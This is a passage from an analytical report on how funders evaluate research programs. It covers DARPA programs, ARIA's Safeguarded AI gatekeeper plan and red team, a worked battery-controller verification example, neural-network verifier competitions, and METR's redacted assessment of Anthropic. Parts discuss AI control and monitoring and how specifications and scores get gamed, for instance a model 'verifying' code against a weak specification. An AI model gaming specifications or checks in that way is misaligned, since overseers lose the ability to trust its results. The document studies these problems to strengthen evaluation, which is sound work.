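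QBI deals with it differently, by having evaluators review a company's entire route to a useful machine. Altepeter said they would check whether each plan can "go the distance" as well as meet next year's milestones. He compared a bad benchmark to judging a space program only by how high its rockets go. A team could break the height record every year with a design that will never reach orbit. Reviewing an entire route takes far more judgement than scoring a single benchmark, which helps explain why the evaluation team is so large.

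Cuts also favour ideas that produce results quickly. DARPA acknowledges that many scientists and engineers think a useful quantum computer of conventional design is decades away. If they are right, the best approach could fail QBI because it wouldn't be ready until 2045. That is a fair result for a program that evaluates what can be built by 2033, but other funders could easily misread it as evidence that the approach doesn't work.

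The harm from cutting a team depends on whether it can find other money. QBI pays no more than half of a company's yearly research costs in Stage C, so a company that loses its place still has the investors who paid the rest. A university group funded entirely by DARPA may have to break up. Restarting its approach then takes longer, because the people who understood it have moved to other jobs.

A small or noisy test can remove the wrong team, whether DARPA uses a fixed threshold or drops the lowest scorer. Dropping the lowest scorer is particularly risky because some team always scores lowest. If three teams are equally good and DARPA drops the lowest scorer each year, two will be gone after two years by chance.

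The remaining team then has nobody to compare itself with. In GALE, BBN missed its Chinese targets but got the best results of any team, so DARPA could see that the difficulty probably wasn't peculiar to BBN. With only one team, DARPA would have had a much harder time telling whether the team was weak or the target was unrealistic.

Competition may also discourage teams from sharing what they learn, since a useful tool could help a rival stay in the program. The threat of being cut didn't stop all sharing in GALE, though nobody outside the teams knows what they held back. During the program's third year, when DARPA could still have dropped any of the teams, Cambridge University, a member of BBN's team, released an improved version of its speech-recognition toolkit. Makhoul also reports that data collected from the web went to the wider GALE community.

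QBI, where one company's success doesn't officially reduce another's chances, provides an example of closer cooperation. Microsoft and Atom Computing are both in Stage C with their own machines. Stanciuc reports that, as part of the program, Microsoft will help Atom Computing with algorithms and quantum error-correction codes. Microsoft would have little reason to do this if only one of them could keep its funding.

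## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: a safety program that cancelled a phase

In the DARPA programs with public records, managers mostly let teams continue, even after a missed target. By contrast, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) cancelled an £18 million award in 2025 before choosing a recipient. The award was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that is probably the largest public effort motivated by provable safety for AI. No team had failed a test, but the program's director had concluded that ordinary progress in AI would soon supply most of what ARIA had planned to pay for.

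An Act of Parliament created ARIA, which funds outside researchers as DARPA does. Each ARIA program has a director, whose job resembles that of a DARPA program manager.

### Checking an AI against a world model

David Dalrymple, the program's first director, thought the usual ways of checking an AI model give little assurance. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) points out that testers can ask a model many questions, or pay skilled people to provoke it, and still miss the situation in which it misbehaves. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers an infinite range of starting conditions.

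The program planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another AI within agreed limits. People and AI assistants would write a world model, which is a mathematical description of the setting where the AI will act, such as a power grid. They would also write a specification, which might limit the chance that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. A powerful AI would then produce a controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification in that world model, and a proof checker would verify the proof.

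Nobody has a perfect model of a power grid, so ARIA wanted proofs that hold for a whole class of models. In the program's first call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), correctness means that

*for every model M in the class, the probability of harm under M ≤ ε*

where ε is the level of risk that society has agreed to accept. Suppose engineers are unsure how demand responds to a heatwave, so they include three models, and the limit is 1 percent. If the chance of a blackout is 0.2 percent in one model, 0.4 percent in another and 1.5 percent in the third, the average is only 0.7 percent. The controller still fails, because it breaks the limit in one of the models. A controller that passes is safe only if the class includes a model close enough to the real grid. DARPA's evaluator has the same difficulty with its models of headset users.

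ARIA divided the work into three areas, and Dalrymple wanted each to disprove a sceptical claim. The work on mathematical tools was meant to show that "safe" can be formally defined for the real world. The machine-learning work was meant to show that training an AI to meet such a specification could be economically competitive, and the applications work was meant to show that people would use the result. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple hoped to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one field, such as grid balancing or clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

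### How ARIA planned to judge the teams

ARIA issued separate calls for proposals for different parts of the program and planned to judge each part differently.

| Part of the program | Date of call | What ARIA would judge | Planned decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | April 2024 | Each team's own success criteria, plus a survey of fellow teams | Second phase, based on the results of the first |
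| Applications | August 2024 | Test problems, data, evaluation methods and a route to real use | Cut from about ten teams to between two and four |
| Social and political questions | October 2024 | Influence on the design of the systems, plus criteria agreed for each project | Continue, change direction or stop |
| Software and interfaces | February 2025 | Requirements, early designs and users' reviews | Go/no-go after 12 months |
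| Machine learning | April and June 2025 | Milestones proposed by the team, plus benchmarks from the application teams | Reports against the milestones until the end of 2027 |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the February call for software teams, contains the only decision about funded teams that ARIA labels "go/no-go". After a year, ARIA would continue, redirect or close each project. Teams building the main software had to show that they had worked out what the theorists needed. Interface teams had to identify, design and test a few tools. ARIA set the date, subject and consequence in advance, but no pass mark, so a team could still argue about whether its list of requirements was complete enough. The year would have ended around June 2026, and ARIA does not appear to have published the outcomes.

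Theory is harder to score, so ARIA let each theory team define its own success criteria, such as proving three properties of a construction. ARIA also planned a confidential survey twice a year. The survey would ask whether other teams were using a team's work and how well that team collaborated. ARIA wanted to use the answers to approximate each team's Shapley value, a game theory measure of its share of the credit for joint work.

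It is the average of what a team adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. Suppose team A's modelling language is worth 2 alone, team B's proof checker is worth nothing alone, and together they are worth 10. A adds 2 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its share is 6. B adds nothing if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its share is 4. B gets credit even though its work is useless alone, which seems right for a program whose parts depend on one another.

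A survey is a crude way to estimate this, though. ARIA expected to spend up to £3.5 million on theory in the first year but only about £1.9 million in the second phase, so the teams would be rating colleagues who might soon compete with them for a smaller budget. Outsiders also couldn't check the answers.

The machine-learning organisation would have had stricter evaluators, because the application teams that were to build its benchmarks would need its tools for their own products. But ARIA promised in its applications call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), that the program's AI systems would be "specifically tailored" to those teams' problems, so the benchmarks would not have been a held-out test.

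ARIA planned to have external experts help it choose between proposals, but to rely mostly on its own staff and other teams it funded to judge results. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the October call for social scientists, includes two partial exceptions, though neither would have tested whether the technology worked. ARIA planned to spend £1 million on a later phase to evaluate the systems' effects on society. It also suggested that social scientists could red-team the governance of the machine-learning organisation.

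ARIA does not appear to have published numerical pass marks for any team. The funding agreements may contain some, because ARIA negotiates milestones with each team.

### Cancelling the machine-learning phase

ARIA wanted a single non-profit organisation in the UK to do all the machine-learning work. In April 2025 it offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA warned in the call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), that "we may choose to fund zero teams" if it was not confident in any of them.

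The competition for the £18 million opened in June, with a deadline of 1 October. Under the rules in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and show that other funders would add at least £3.6 million if they won.

ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview dated 28 November 2025. He had told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised that this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. If ARIA kept to its original deadline, they probably decided around late September.

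Dalrymple thought a dedicated team had become much less valuable because he expected many of the capabilities it would develop "to come online soon by default". Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he had expected. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had found the same pattern in its tests of long software tasks. His forecast wasn't a judgment of the applicants, whose final proposals were not yet due.

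That is good evidence of fast progress in software, but the award covered more than software. The organisation was supposed to build world models, reason consistently from them, verify safety and train controllers. Dalrymple's view on proofs has since gained support, because by late 2026 AI had helped settle famous conjectures and verified large amounts of code. Those successes are weaker evidence that a general model can write a trustworthy description of a power grid or train a controller that provably keeps the grid stable.

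Managers usually have reason to protect what they designed, so Dalrymple's willingness to drop a central part of his own program makes his account more credible. But he didn't have to give up the money, because ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools, as Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 revision of the program's thesis.

Because of the timing, ARIA decided without two kinds of evidence it had arranged to collect. One was the opinion of outside evaluators, who were due to help review the proposals. Dalrymple's account of the decision mentions only ARIA staff.

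The other was a set of forecasts. ARIA had asked every applicant to propose a metric for each of the four technical objectives, measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools, and predict how the metrics would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. ARIA could have used the answers to estimate how much a dedicated team would add, which was what Dalrymple had come to doubt. It could have asked for only those few pages of the 50-page application, since it would have been unfair to make people finish the rest for an award that ARIA expected not to make.

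The cancellation also disrupted the evaluation of other teams. Under ARIA's timetable, the machine-learning organisation would have approved the software teams' requirements in May 2026 and taken over maintaining their code in 2027. The application teams no longer had a machine-learning organisation to evaluate with their benchmarks. ARIA does not appear to have said publicly who took over approving the requirements.

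### From power grids to cybersecurity

In early 2026, ARIA dropped the planned second phase of the applications area too. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous AI openly available. Progress had disproved that assumption, and ARIA decided that tools for cybersecurity were more urgent.

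ARIA let the existing application teams finish their projects and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. It never carried out the planned cut to two to four teams in its original form, so the fact that most of these projects ended in 2026 does not necessarily mean that the teams failed.

The new focus reversed an earlier decision. In August 2024, ARIA had excluded verified software from the applications call because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. By late 2026, the agency was spending £22 million on eight projects to verify software and hardware. Dalrymple's reasons were that the program needed to have an effect sooner and that researchers get feedback faster in information technology.

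These are sensible reasons, but the change also makes the program's task easier. A team can list the messages a piece of software might receive far more completely than the ways a power grid might fail. Success would show that AI can help verify important software, but it would provide much less support for Dalrymple's original claim that people can verify an AI system acting in the physical world.

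Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann became director. Ammann had worked on the program since before its launch and was the other colleague in the conversation that led to the cancellation. Her revised thesis adds that the program changed direction partly because an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

Ammann defines success in the narrow sense as producing "credible proof points" before the program ends in late 2027. She counts both verifying more kinds of system and getting verified systems closer to real use as progress. She also wants users to be able to compare the results with existing baselines. But she sets no go/no-go tests or numerical targets for teams, and plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious. That is reasonable when AI is improving so quickly, though it will make it hard to say in 2027 whether the program did better or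 worse than ARIA had hoped.

### An independent red team

The cybersecurity projects have a much stronger evaluation plan than the earlier parts of the program. In May 2026, ARIA invited proposals for several building teams and one central red team. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) bars any organisation from doing both jobs. ARIA pays the builders through research agreements and the red team through a separate service contract.

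The work runs in eight-week cycles. Builders spend six weeks making and verifying a component while the red team watches with a full view of their work. The red team then attacks the component for a week. In the last week, the builders study its report and agree on a new target with ARIA.

Unlike DARPA in PROVERS, ARIA wants its red team to test the whole assurance case, including gaps in the specification and assumptions about unverified parts. It also requires builders to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can examine what each proof covers.

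The red team may not have enough time or money. In HACMS, attackers had six weeks with each vehicle. ARIA allows one week and expected the red team to handle three to five building teams at once. ARIA has since funded eight projects and is still inviting more builders on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*.

ARIA budgeted £2 million to £3 million for the red team until November 2027, which leaves time for about seven cycles. At £2.5 million, that is roughly £71,000 per assessment with five teams, or £45,000 with eight if the budget stays the same. ARIA expected each building team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing alone. AI should make attacks cheaper, but it also helps the builders.

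ARIA lists nine criteria for judging the builders, without giving them weights. They include the precision of the specification, the realism of the assumed threat, the results of red-teaming, and whether AI greatly increased what the team could do. A team that makes a breakthrough may receive extra money, but ARIA doesn't say in the call what happens to a team whose systems keep failing.

Choosing a new target every eight weeks should stop the work from becoming too easy as AI improves, which is a risk for expMath's fixed targets. But it also makes progress harder to measure. If the red team breaks a simple component in October but not a complex one in March, the builders may have improved, or the attackers may have needed more than a week to understand the complex one. ARIA could address this by occasionally asking a team to rebuild an early target with its latest methods.

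The first cycle was due to end in late October 2026. ARIA wants the red team's reports to be clear enough to serve as an external record, but it does not appear to have published any by early December.

This arrangement resembles HACMS. Kathleen Fisher, the first HACMS manager, now runs ARIA, but she had not yet started when Dalrymple gave his interview. Both Dalrymple and Ammann cite HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Neither mentions the weaknesses that Draper's red team found in the final vehicles, although ARIA does warn in its cybersecurity call that specifications may be incomplete.

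ARIA has released a conversation in which Fisher, Dalrymple and Ammann discuss the program's progress and ambitions, but the written description of the conversation doesn't mention evaluation. Fisher does not appear to have written publicly about how ARIA should judge these teams, or said whether she influenced the red team's design.

### Stopping by judgment and stopping by score

A funder can use a good test to judge whether a team can do the work, but not whether the work is still worth paying for. ARIA's machine-learning organisation could have met every milestone until 2027 and still delivered something anyone could get from a public model, which is also the risk with expMath's fixed targets.

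A simple calculation shows why a director might stop without being certain. Let *p* be the chance that general models supply a capability anyway, *q* the chance that a dedicated team would succeed, and *V* the value of the capability if nobody else supplies it. If the two chances are independent and the team adds nothing when general models succeed, then

*expected benefit of the award = (1 − p) × q × V*

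If *q* is 30 percent and *p* rises from 40 to 80 percent, the award's expected benefit falls by two-thirds, from 0.18*V* to 0.06*V*, even though the applicants are as good as before.

Judgments about the outside world have the opposite weakness: they don't help detect a bad team. If ARIA had made the award, METR's measurements would not have shown that the winner's proofs relied on poor world models. Such judgments are also easier to misuse. A director could cite outside progress to end a project just before an embarrassing test, or cite a coming breakthrough to continue a failing one. That wasn't the problem at ARIA, because it had no team to test.

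Outsiders can check a decision based on a score if the funder publishes the test, the result, the pass mark and the date it set the pass mark. Sometimes they can also rerun the test. To check a judgment like Dalrymple's, they need a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Dalrymple gave his reasons and evidence and explained who took part in the decision, which is more than DARPA has published about the companies missing from its quantum program. But he didn't specify which capabilities would arrive, when, or how confident he was. If general models still write poor world models in 2028, he could say that "soon" meant a later date.

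A checkable forecast might have given an 80 percent chance that by the end of 2026 a public model would solve at least 70 percent of the application teams' test problems within a fixed computing budget. It would take several dated forecasts like this to show whether a director's judgment deserved trust, since even a well-judged 80 percent forecast fails one time in five.

ARIA already had much of the material for this. It had asked its application teams to write problems of increasing difficulty and ways to score the solutions. The team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. ARIA could give such problems to each new general model and publish the scores. Good scores would support Dalrymple's decision. If the models find the proofs but build poor world models, world modelling might be the part of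 the cancelled work that still needs a dedicated team.

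## What the cases share, where they differ, and how a provable AI program could use them

The table compares the evaluation arrangements in ten programs. "Not public" means the funder does not appear to have released a rule or result.

| Program | Evaluator | Who pays and chooses the evaluator | Who picks systems and properties | What builders can't see before the test | What outsiders can read | Cost of failing |
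|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | Red team led by Draper | DARPA | Builders, guided partly by the red team's findings | The attacks | A short final report, without the detailed assessments | A list of repairs |
| PROVERS | Sandia and a red team | DARPA | Platform teams, which are also performers | Nothing, for software changes | Performers' papers and some code | Not public |
| Assured Autonomy | Developers and vehicle suppliers | DARPA | Vehicle suppliers | Not public | A summary with almost no figures | Not public |
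| ANSR | Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | DARPA | STR builds the missions; teams write their own claims | Not public | Performers' papers | Scores may affect funding |
| Intrinsic Cognitive Security | Probably Apogee Research | DARPA | Builders | New studies of people | Performers' papers | Results affect funding |
| expMath | Unnamed teams | DARPA | Evaluators | The test problems | No results yet | Not public |
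| GALE | DARPA's judges | DARPA | DARPA | The documents, until the test began | Scores for some years | DARPA could drop the worst team |
| LINC | A member of the government's team | DARPA | The testers | The dimensions of the final course | No results | The whole program could end |
| Quantum Benchmarking Initiative | About 200 experts | DARPA | Companies | Does not apply | Names of the companies that advance | No place in the next stage |
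| Safeguarded AI (cybersecurity) | One central red team | ARIA | Builders and ARIA together | The attacks | Builders' specifications and proofs | Not public |

In all ten programs the funder pays the evaluators, and in all but Assured Autonomy the evaluators are largely separate from the builders. Most evaluators can also see what they need, such as source code in HACMS or confidential designs in the quantum program. A provable AI program could adopt these practices with little controversy.

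The programs differ most in who sets the test. DARPA could choose the documents for GALE because anyone can ask for a translation without knowing how the software works. It is much harder to write a safety property for a headset or a helicopter without knowing its design, which helps explain why DARPA left so much of the choice of properties to builders. Claims about the safety of an AI system depend on its design too, so a funder can't simply copy GALE. It can let builders propose properties and have someone else add to the list and decide which ones to test.

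Most programs are weakest at publishing their evaluations and attaching consequences to the results. HACMS is the only verification program whose evaluators have published their own account. LINC and GALE are the only programs in which DARPA said in advance that a poor result in a particular test could end someone's funding. These gaps are easy to fix, because writing down a pass mark and releasing a score take little work compared with six weeks of attacks.

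### A battery that must stay below 45°C

Suppose a provable AI program funds a team that has trained a small neural network to decide how fast to charge a large battery. The team says it has proved that the battery always stays below 45°C. The numbers in this example are invented.

In the team's model, the temperature changes each minute according to

*T′ = T + 0.0002 × I² − 0.05 × (T − A)*

where *T* is the battery's temperature now, *T′* is its temperature a minute later, *I* is the charging current in amps and *A* is the temperature of the surrounding air. The middle term is heating by the current and the last is cooling by the air. The team assumes that the air is never warmer than 35°C and that the charger can't deliver more than 100 amps. It also says that its network never asks for more than 40 amps when the battery is at 40°C or above.

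If the battery is below 40°C, then even at full current

*T′ < 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 35 + 0.0002 × 100² = 41.75*

If it is at 40°C or above but still below 45°C, the 40-amp rule applies and

*T′ < 0.95 × 45 + 0.05 × 35 + 0.0002 × 40² = 44.82*

So a battery that starts below 45°C stays below it. Before the team begins work, the funder could publish these tests:

| Test | Evaluator | Pass mark | Consequence of failing |
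|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the proof | A verification group with no part in the project | A proof checker accepts the arithmetic, and two unrelated tools confirm the 40-amp rule for the installed network | Testing stops, and the team withdraws the claim until it passes |
| Audit the specification | The battery's operator, a battery engineer and a formal-methods specialist | The specification rejects all 20 faulty controllers that the auditors write | The team revises the specification and repeats the proof test |
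| Check the model | A battery-testing laboratory | The proof's heating and cooling figures hold for all 60 batteries that the laboratory picks | The claim shrinks to the ages and conditions that passed |
| Attack the system | A red team that took no part in the design | In six weeks, no attack within the claimed conditions brings the battery to 45°C | The funder withholds money for field trials until the team passes a repeat test |
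| Change the system | The operator, who picks five past changes for ordinary engineers to repeat | A valid proof within three working days for at least four changes, with the specification frozen | The next phase pays for better tools, not a bigger system |
| Compare with a baseline | The testing laboratory | Better than a conventional controller on a measure the operator chose in advance, and no easier to attack | The funder declines the option for the next phase |

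Only the last test can end the project. A team can repair a wrong model or a weak specification, and teams that expect one mistake to end their project tend to choose easy targets.

### Rerunning the proof

A proof checker can confirm the arithmetic in a moment. The 40-amp rule is harder to confirm, because nobody can check it by reading a network whose behaviour depends on thousands of numbers learned in training. The team has to use a network verifier, a program that calculates how high the network's output could go over a range of inputs. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier splits the range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each.

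Network verifiers can have bugs, and VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, provides unusually good evidence of how often they go wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each of which asks whether a given network can break a given rule. Of these, 186 concern networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and three tools solved all 186. These networks have five inputs and 300 neurons, which is probably similar in size to a battery controller's network, so existing tools can probably check the 40-amp rule.

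A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it gives no answer. If *p* is the chance that an answer is correct, answering pays only when

*10p − 150(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.9375*

A tool that is less than about 94 percent sure does better to stay out.

The organisers can check a report that a network can break the rule much more easily than a report that it is safe. A tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A tool that reports "safe" supplies nothing comparable, so the organisers discover a wrong "safe" answer only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the wrong answer earns 10 points.

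Some problems in the competition have known answers, which could close this gap. One set encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, and the researcher who made them knows which half have solutions. Another set contains counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find. But Ladner and colleagues suggest using known answers to determine correctness as an idea for future competitions to explore.

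In 2026, the organisers counted 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, produced 955 of them, and its developer blames a last-minute bug for invalid counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, produced one, and five tools produced none. NeuralSAT produced 94 and still came fourth. At 150 points each, its penalties would have totalled 14,100 points, but a tool's score on a set of problems can't fall below zero. On the aircraft problems, for example, Agate's total of −6,050 points became a score of 0.

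That is reasonable in a competition, where one bug shouldn't cancel out a year's work. But it would be a bad rule for the battery, because one wrong "safe" answer could start a fire. The evaluators should therefore stop if either verifier finds a counterexample, however well the team has done elsewhere.

They also need two tools that don't share code, since a shared bug would make both give the same wrong answer. Several entrants build on the same library or methods as α,β-CROWN, but new tools now take much less work to write. Researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and it had no recorded errors.

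It would be better still if verifiers produced a proof that a small, separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. The equivalent competition for ordinary software is further along. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) covers both verifiers and validators, which check the results of other tools.

Rounding can also matter. In earlier years, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met a problem's conditions only approximately, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns full points, but it can't count against a tool that answered "safe". For the battery, the simplest precaution is to prove a limit of 39.9 amps instead of 40, so that small rounding errors in the controller's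 chip don't affect the result.

The evaluators then have to confirm that the proof is about the right network. ARIA notes in its revised program thesis that anyone who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system being evaluated. Here, the evaluators can copy the network from the installed controller and compare it with the file used in the proof.

Finally, they list every assumption behind the proof, including the heating and cooling figures, the 35°C limit on air temperature, the 100-amp limit on the charger, an accurate temperature reading, and a controller that responds every minute. The laboratory or the red team then tests each assumption.

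### Auditing the specification

A controller that never charges the battery would satisfy the specification. If the specification limits only the average temperature, a controller could also satisfy it by keeping the average below 45°C while a single cell reaches 60°C. Specification mistakes like these matter more as AI makes proofs easier to produce. ARIA expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and it funds work on tools to help people examine them.

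Benchmarks for AI-written verified code face the same problem, because a model can "verify" almost any program against a weak enough specification. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye and colleagues test specifications by checking whether they accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. The best model they tried wrote a satisfactory specification for only about half the tasks. Models have improved much since then, but the method is still useful. In *CLEVER* (2025), Thakur and colleagues ask a model to write a specification and then prove that it is equivalent to a hidden one written beforehand.

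The battery's auditors could use both methods. They would write 20 faulty controllers, including one that never charges and one that lets a single cell overheat, and check whether the specification rejects them all. An engineer who hasn't seen the team's specification would also write a second one from the operator's description of the battery's purpose. Where the two specifications differ, the auditors would ask the operator which is right. Neither method would catch a hazard that the auditors, the engineer and the operator all overlook.

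It helps to start this audit early. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends involving test teams from the beginning of development. It also advises them to check that requirements are testable in practice as well as in principle. For example, a team can't test the requirement "the battery never overheats" until someone decides where to measure the temperature.

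### Testing the model and attacking the machine

In its heating term, the team's model uses the figure 0.0002, which depends on the battery's electrical resistance. Resistance usually rises with age. If it doubles, the figure becomes 0.0004, and at 40 amps in air at 35°C the battery settles at

*35 + 0.0004 × 40² ÷ 0.05 = 47.8°C*

The network still satisfies the 40-amp rule and the proof is still valid, but the battery is too hot. If the cooling figure is right, the proof works for heating figures up to about 0.00031, so the laboratory has to find out whether real batteries stay below that.

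The laboratory should pick the batteries itself and include old ones, because the team may have measured only new ones. If all 60 pass, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 5 percent on the share of similar batteries that would fail. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the laboratory would need to test 300 with no failures. If batteries over eight years old fail, the team can still make its claim for younger ones, as long as the operator agrees to replace each battery by the time it is eight years old.

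Evaluators should also agree on the model before comparing tools. In a competition for verifying neural networks that control physical systems, reported by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), one tool represented the problems differently from the others, and the results diverged on two problems, a pendulum and a system that controls a vehicle's orientation. With the battery, one tool might hold the current constant for a whole minute while another lets it vary, so a disagreement wouldn't necessarily mean that either had a bug.

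The red team gets the source code, the proof and an installed battery. As in the second phase of HACMS, it should also start with some access, such as control of the messages that request more power.

One obvious target is the temperature sensor. If it reads 3°C low, the controller may allow full current until the battery is actually at 43°C, and the battery could reach 44.6°C a minute later. If the sensor reads 4°C low, the battery could reach about 45.6°C. The proof therefore has a margin of about 3.4°C for sensor error, which the team may not have noticed.

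A false reading refutes the claim unless the team listed accurate readings as an assumption. The funder needs to settle such questions before the attack. It should still ask the red team to report attacks that fall outside the claim, and publish how many attacks succeeded within the claim and how many outside it. Without the second number, the program could easily repeat the HACMS publicity.

### Changing the battery and removing the proof

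After the attack, the operator picks five changes from its maintenance records. One might be a new type of cell that requires the team to retrain the network. A laboratory assistant records how many hours people spend restoring the proof, instead of counting changed lines, as PROVERS does.

Retraining can improve a network's performance but make it harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two image classifiers of the same basic design, one wider than the other. The wider network classified 85.4 percent of images correctly, compared with 83.5 percent for the narrower one. But a verifier could guarantee the right answer despite small changes to the image for only 60.3 percent of images with the wider network, compared with 66.0 percent with the narrower one. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of images with the wider network and 6.6 percent with the narrower one. A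 team that improves its charging speed could lose its guarantee in the same way, so the evaluators should include at least one retrained network among the five changes.

The last test compares the verified controller with alternatives, which HACMS never did. One simple alternative is to charge at 100 amps below 40°C and at 40 amps above, which needs no neural network and satisfies the same proof. The learned controller is worth having only if it does something else better, such as wearing out the battery more slowly.

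The other alternative is a neural network that a second team builds and tests by conventional methods on the same budget. The laboratory could install both networks in identical boxes and have the red team attack them without knowing which one has a proof. If the conventional network breaks more often, that is good evidence for verification. If neither breaks, the proof may still be worth paying for because it covers conditions that the red team did not try in those six weeks, but the funder would have no direct evidence that it made the battery safer.

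### When teams aim at the score

A team that could lose money might limit its safety claim to air temperatures below 15°C. Before the team writes its claim, the operator can prevent this by listing the conditions it needs the claim to cover. The evaluators can then report how much of that list the claim covers.

Teams can also fill a list of achievements with easy results. VNN-COMP now has a check on this, a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple that tries two standard techniques and then stops. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 46 percent. On one set of image problems it solved 81.7 percent, while the best tools solved 84.4 percent, so a high score there is weak evidence that a tool is good. A funder could run a similar tool on the properties a team proposes, and give credit mainly for those it can't prove.

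Hidden tests also help. In the previous year's contest, entrants had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers released the final test sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

These measures don't stop entrants from influencing what the test covers. In VNN-COMP, entrants may propose problems, and a set of problems enters the main track only if at least half of the entrants vote for it. The organisers score the less popular sets separately, so the difficult ones aren't dropped. In a funded program, someone who isn't competing should choose the problems.

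No scoring rule will reveal a hazard that nobody listed, such as a charger fault that heats the battery when the controller has switched the charger off. A red team might find such a hazard if its contract lets it look beyond the written claim.

### What a company lets an evaluator publish

A battery maker can show its controller to a university laboratory without much risk. AI companies are more secretive about their leading models, and an evaluator may see far more than it can publish. The nonprofit METR ran into this problem in 2026 when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment involved estimates rather than proofs, but a provable AI program would face the same difficulties with access.

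METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of judging such things accurately.

For the later assessment, METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. They could examine training statistics, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, among other things (METR, quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). They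 estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

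The public sentence agreed with the company's central estimate but understated how close the company was to two, a number that mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold,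 based on what it expected from future models.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, since faster competitors could add to the danger METR was assessing. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning and have to take METR's word for much of its conclusion, just as they have to take DARPA's word about quantum companies.

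METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all.

These terms were better than those of two other reviews that autumn. For a September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, although METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers can't learn anything from a vetoed review, and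 may never know it existed.

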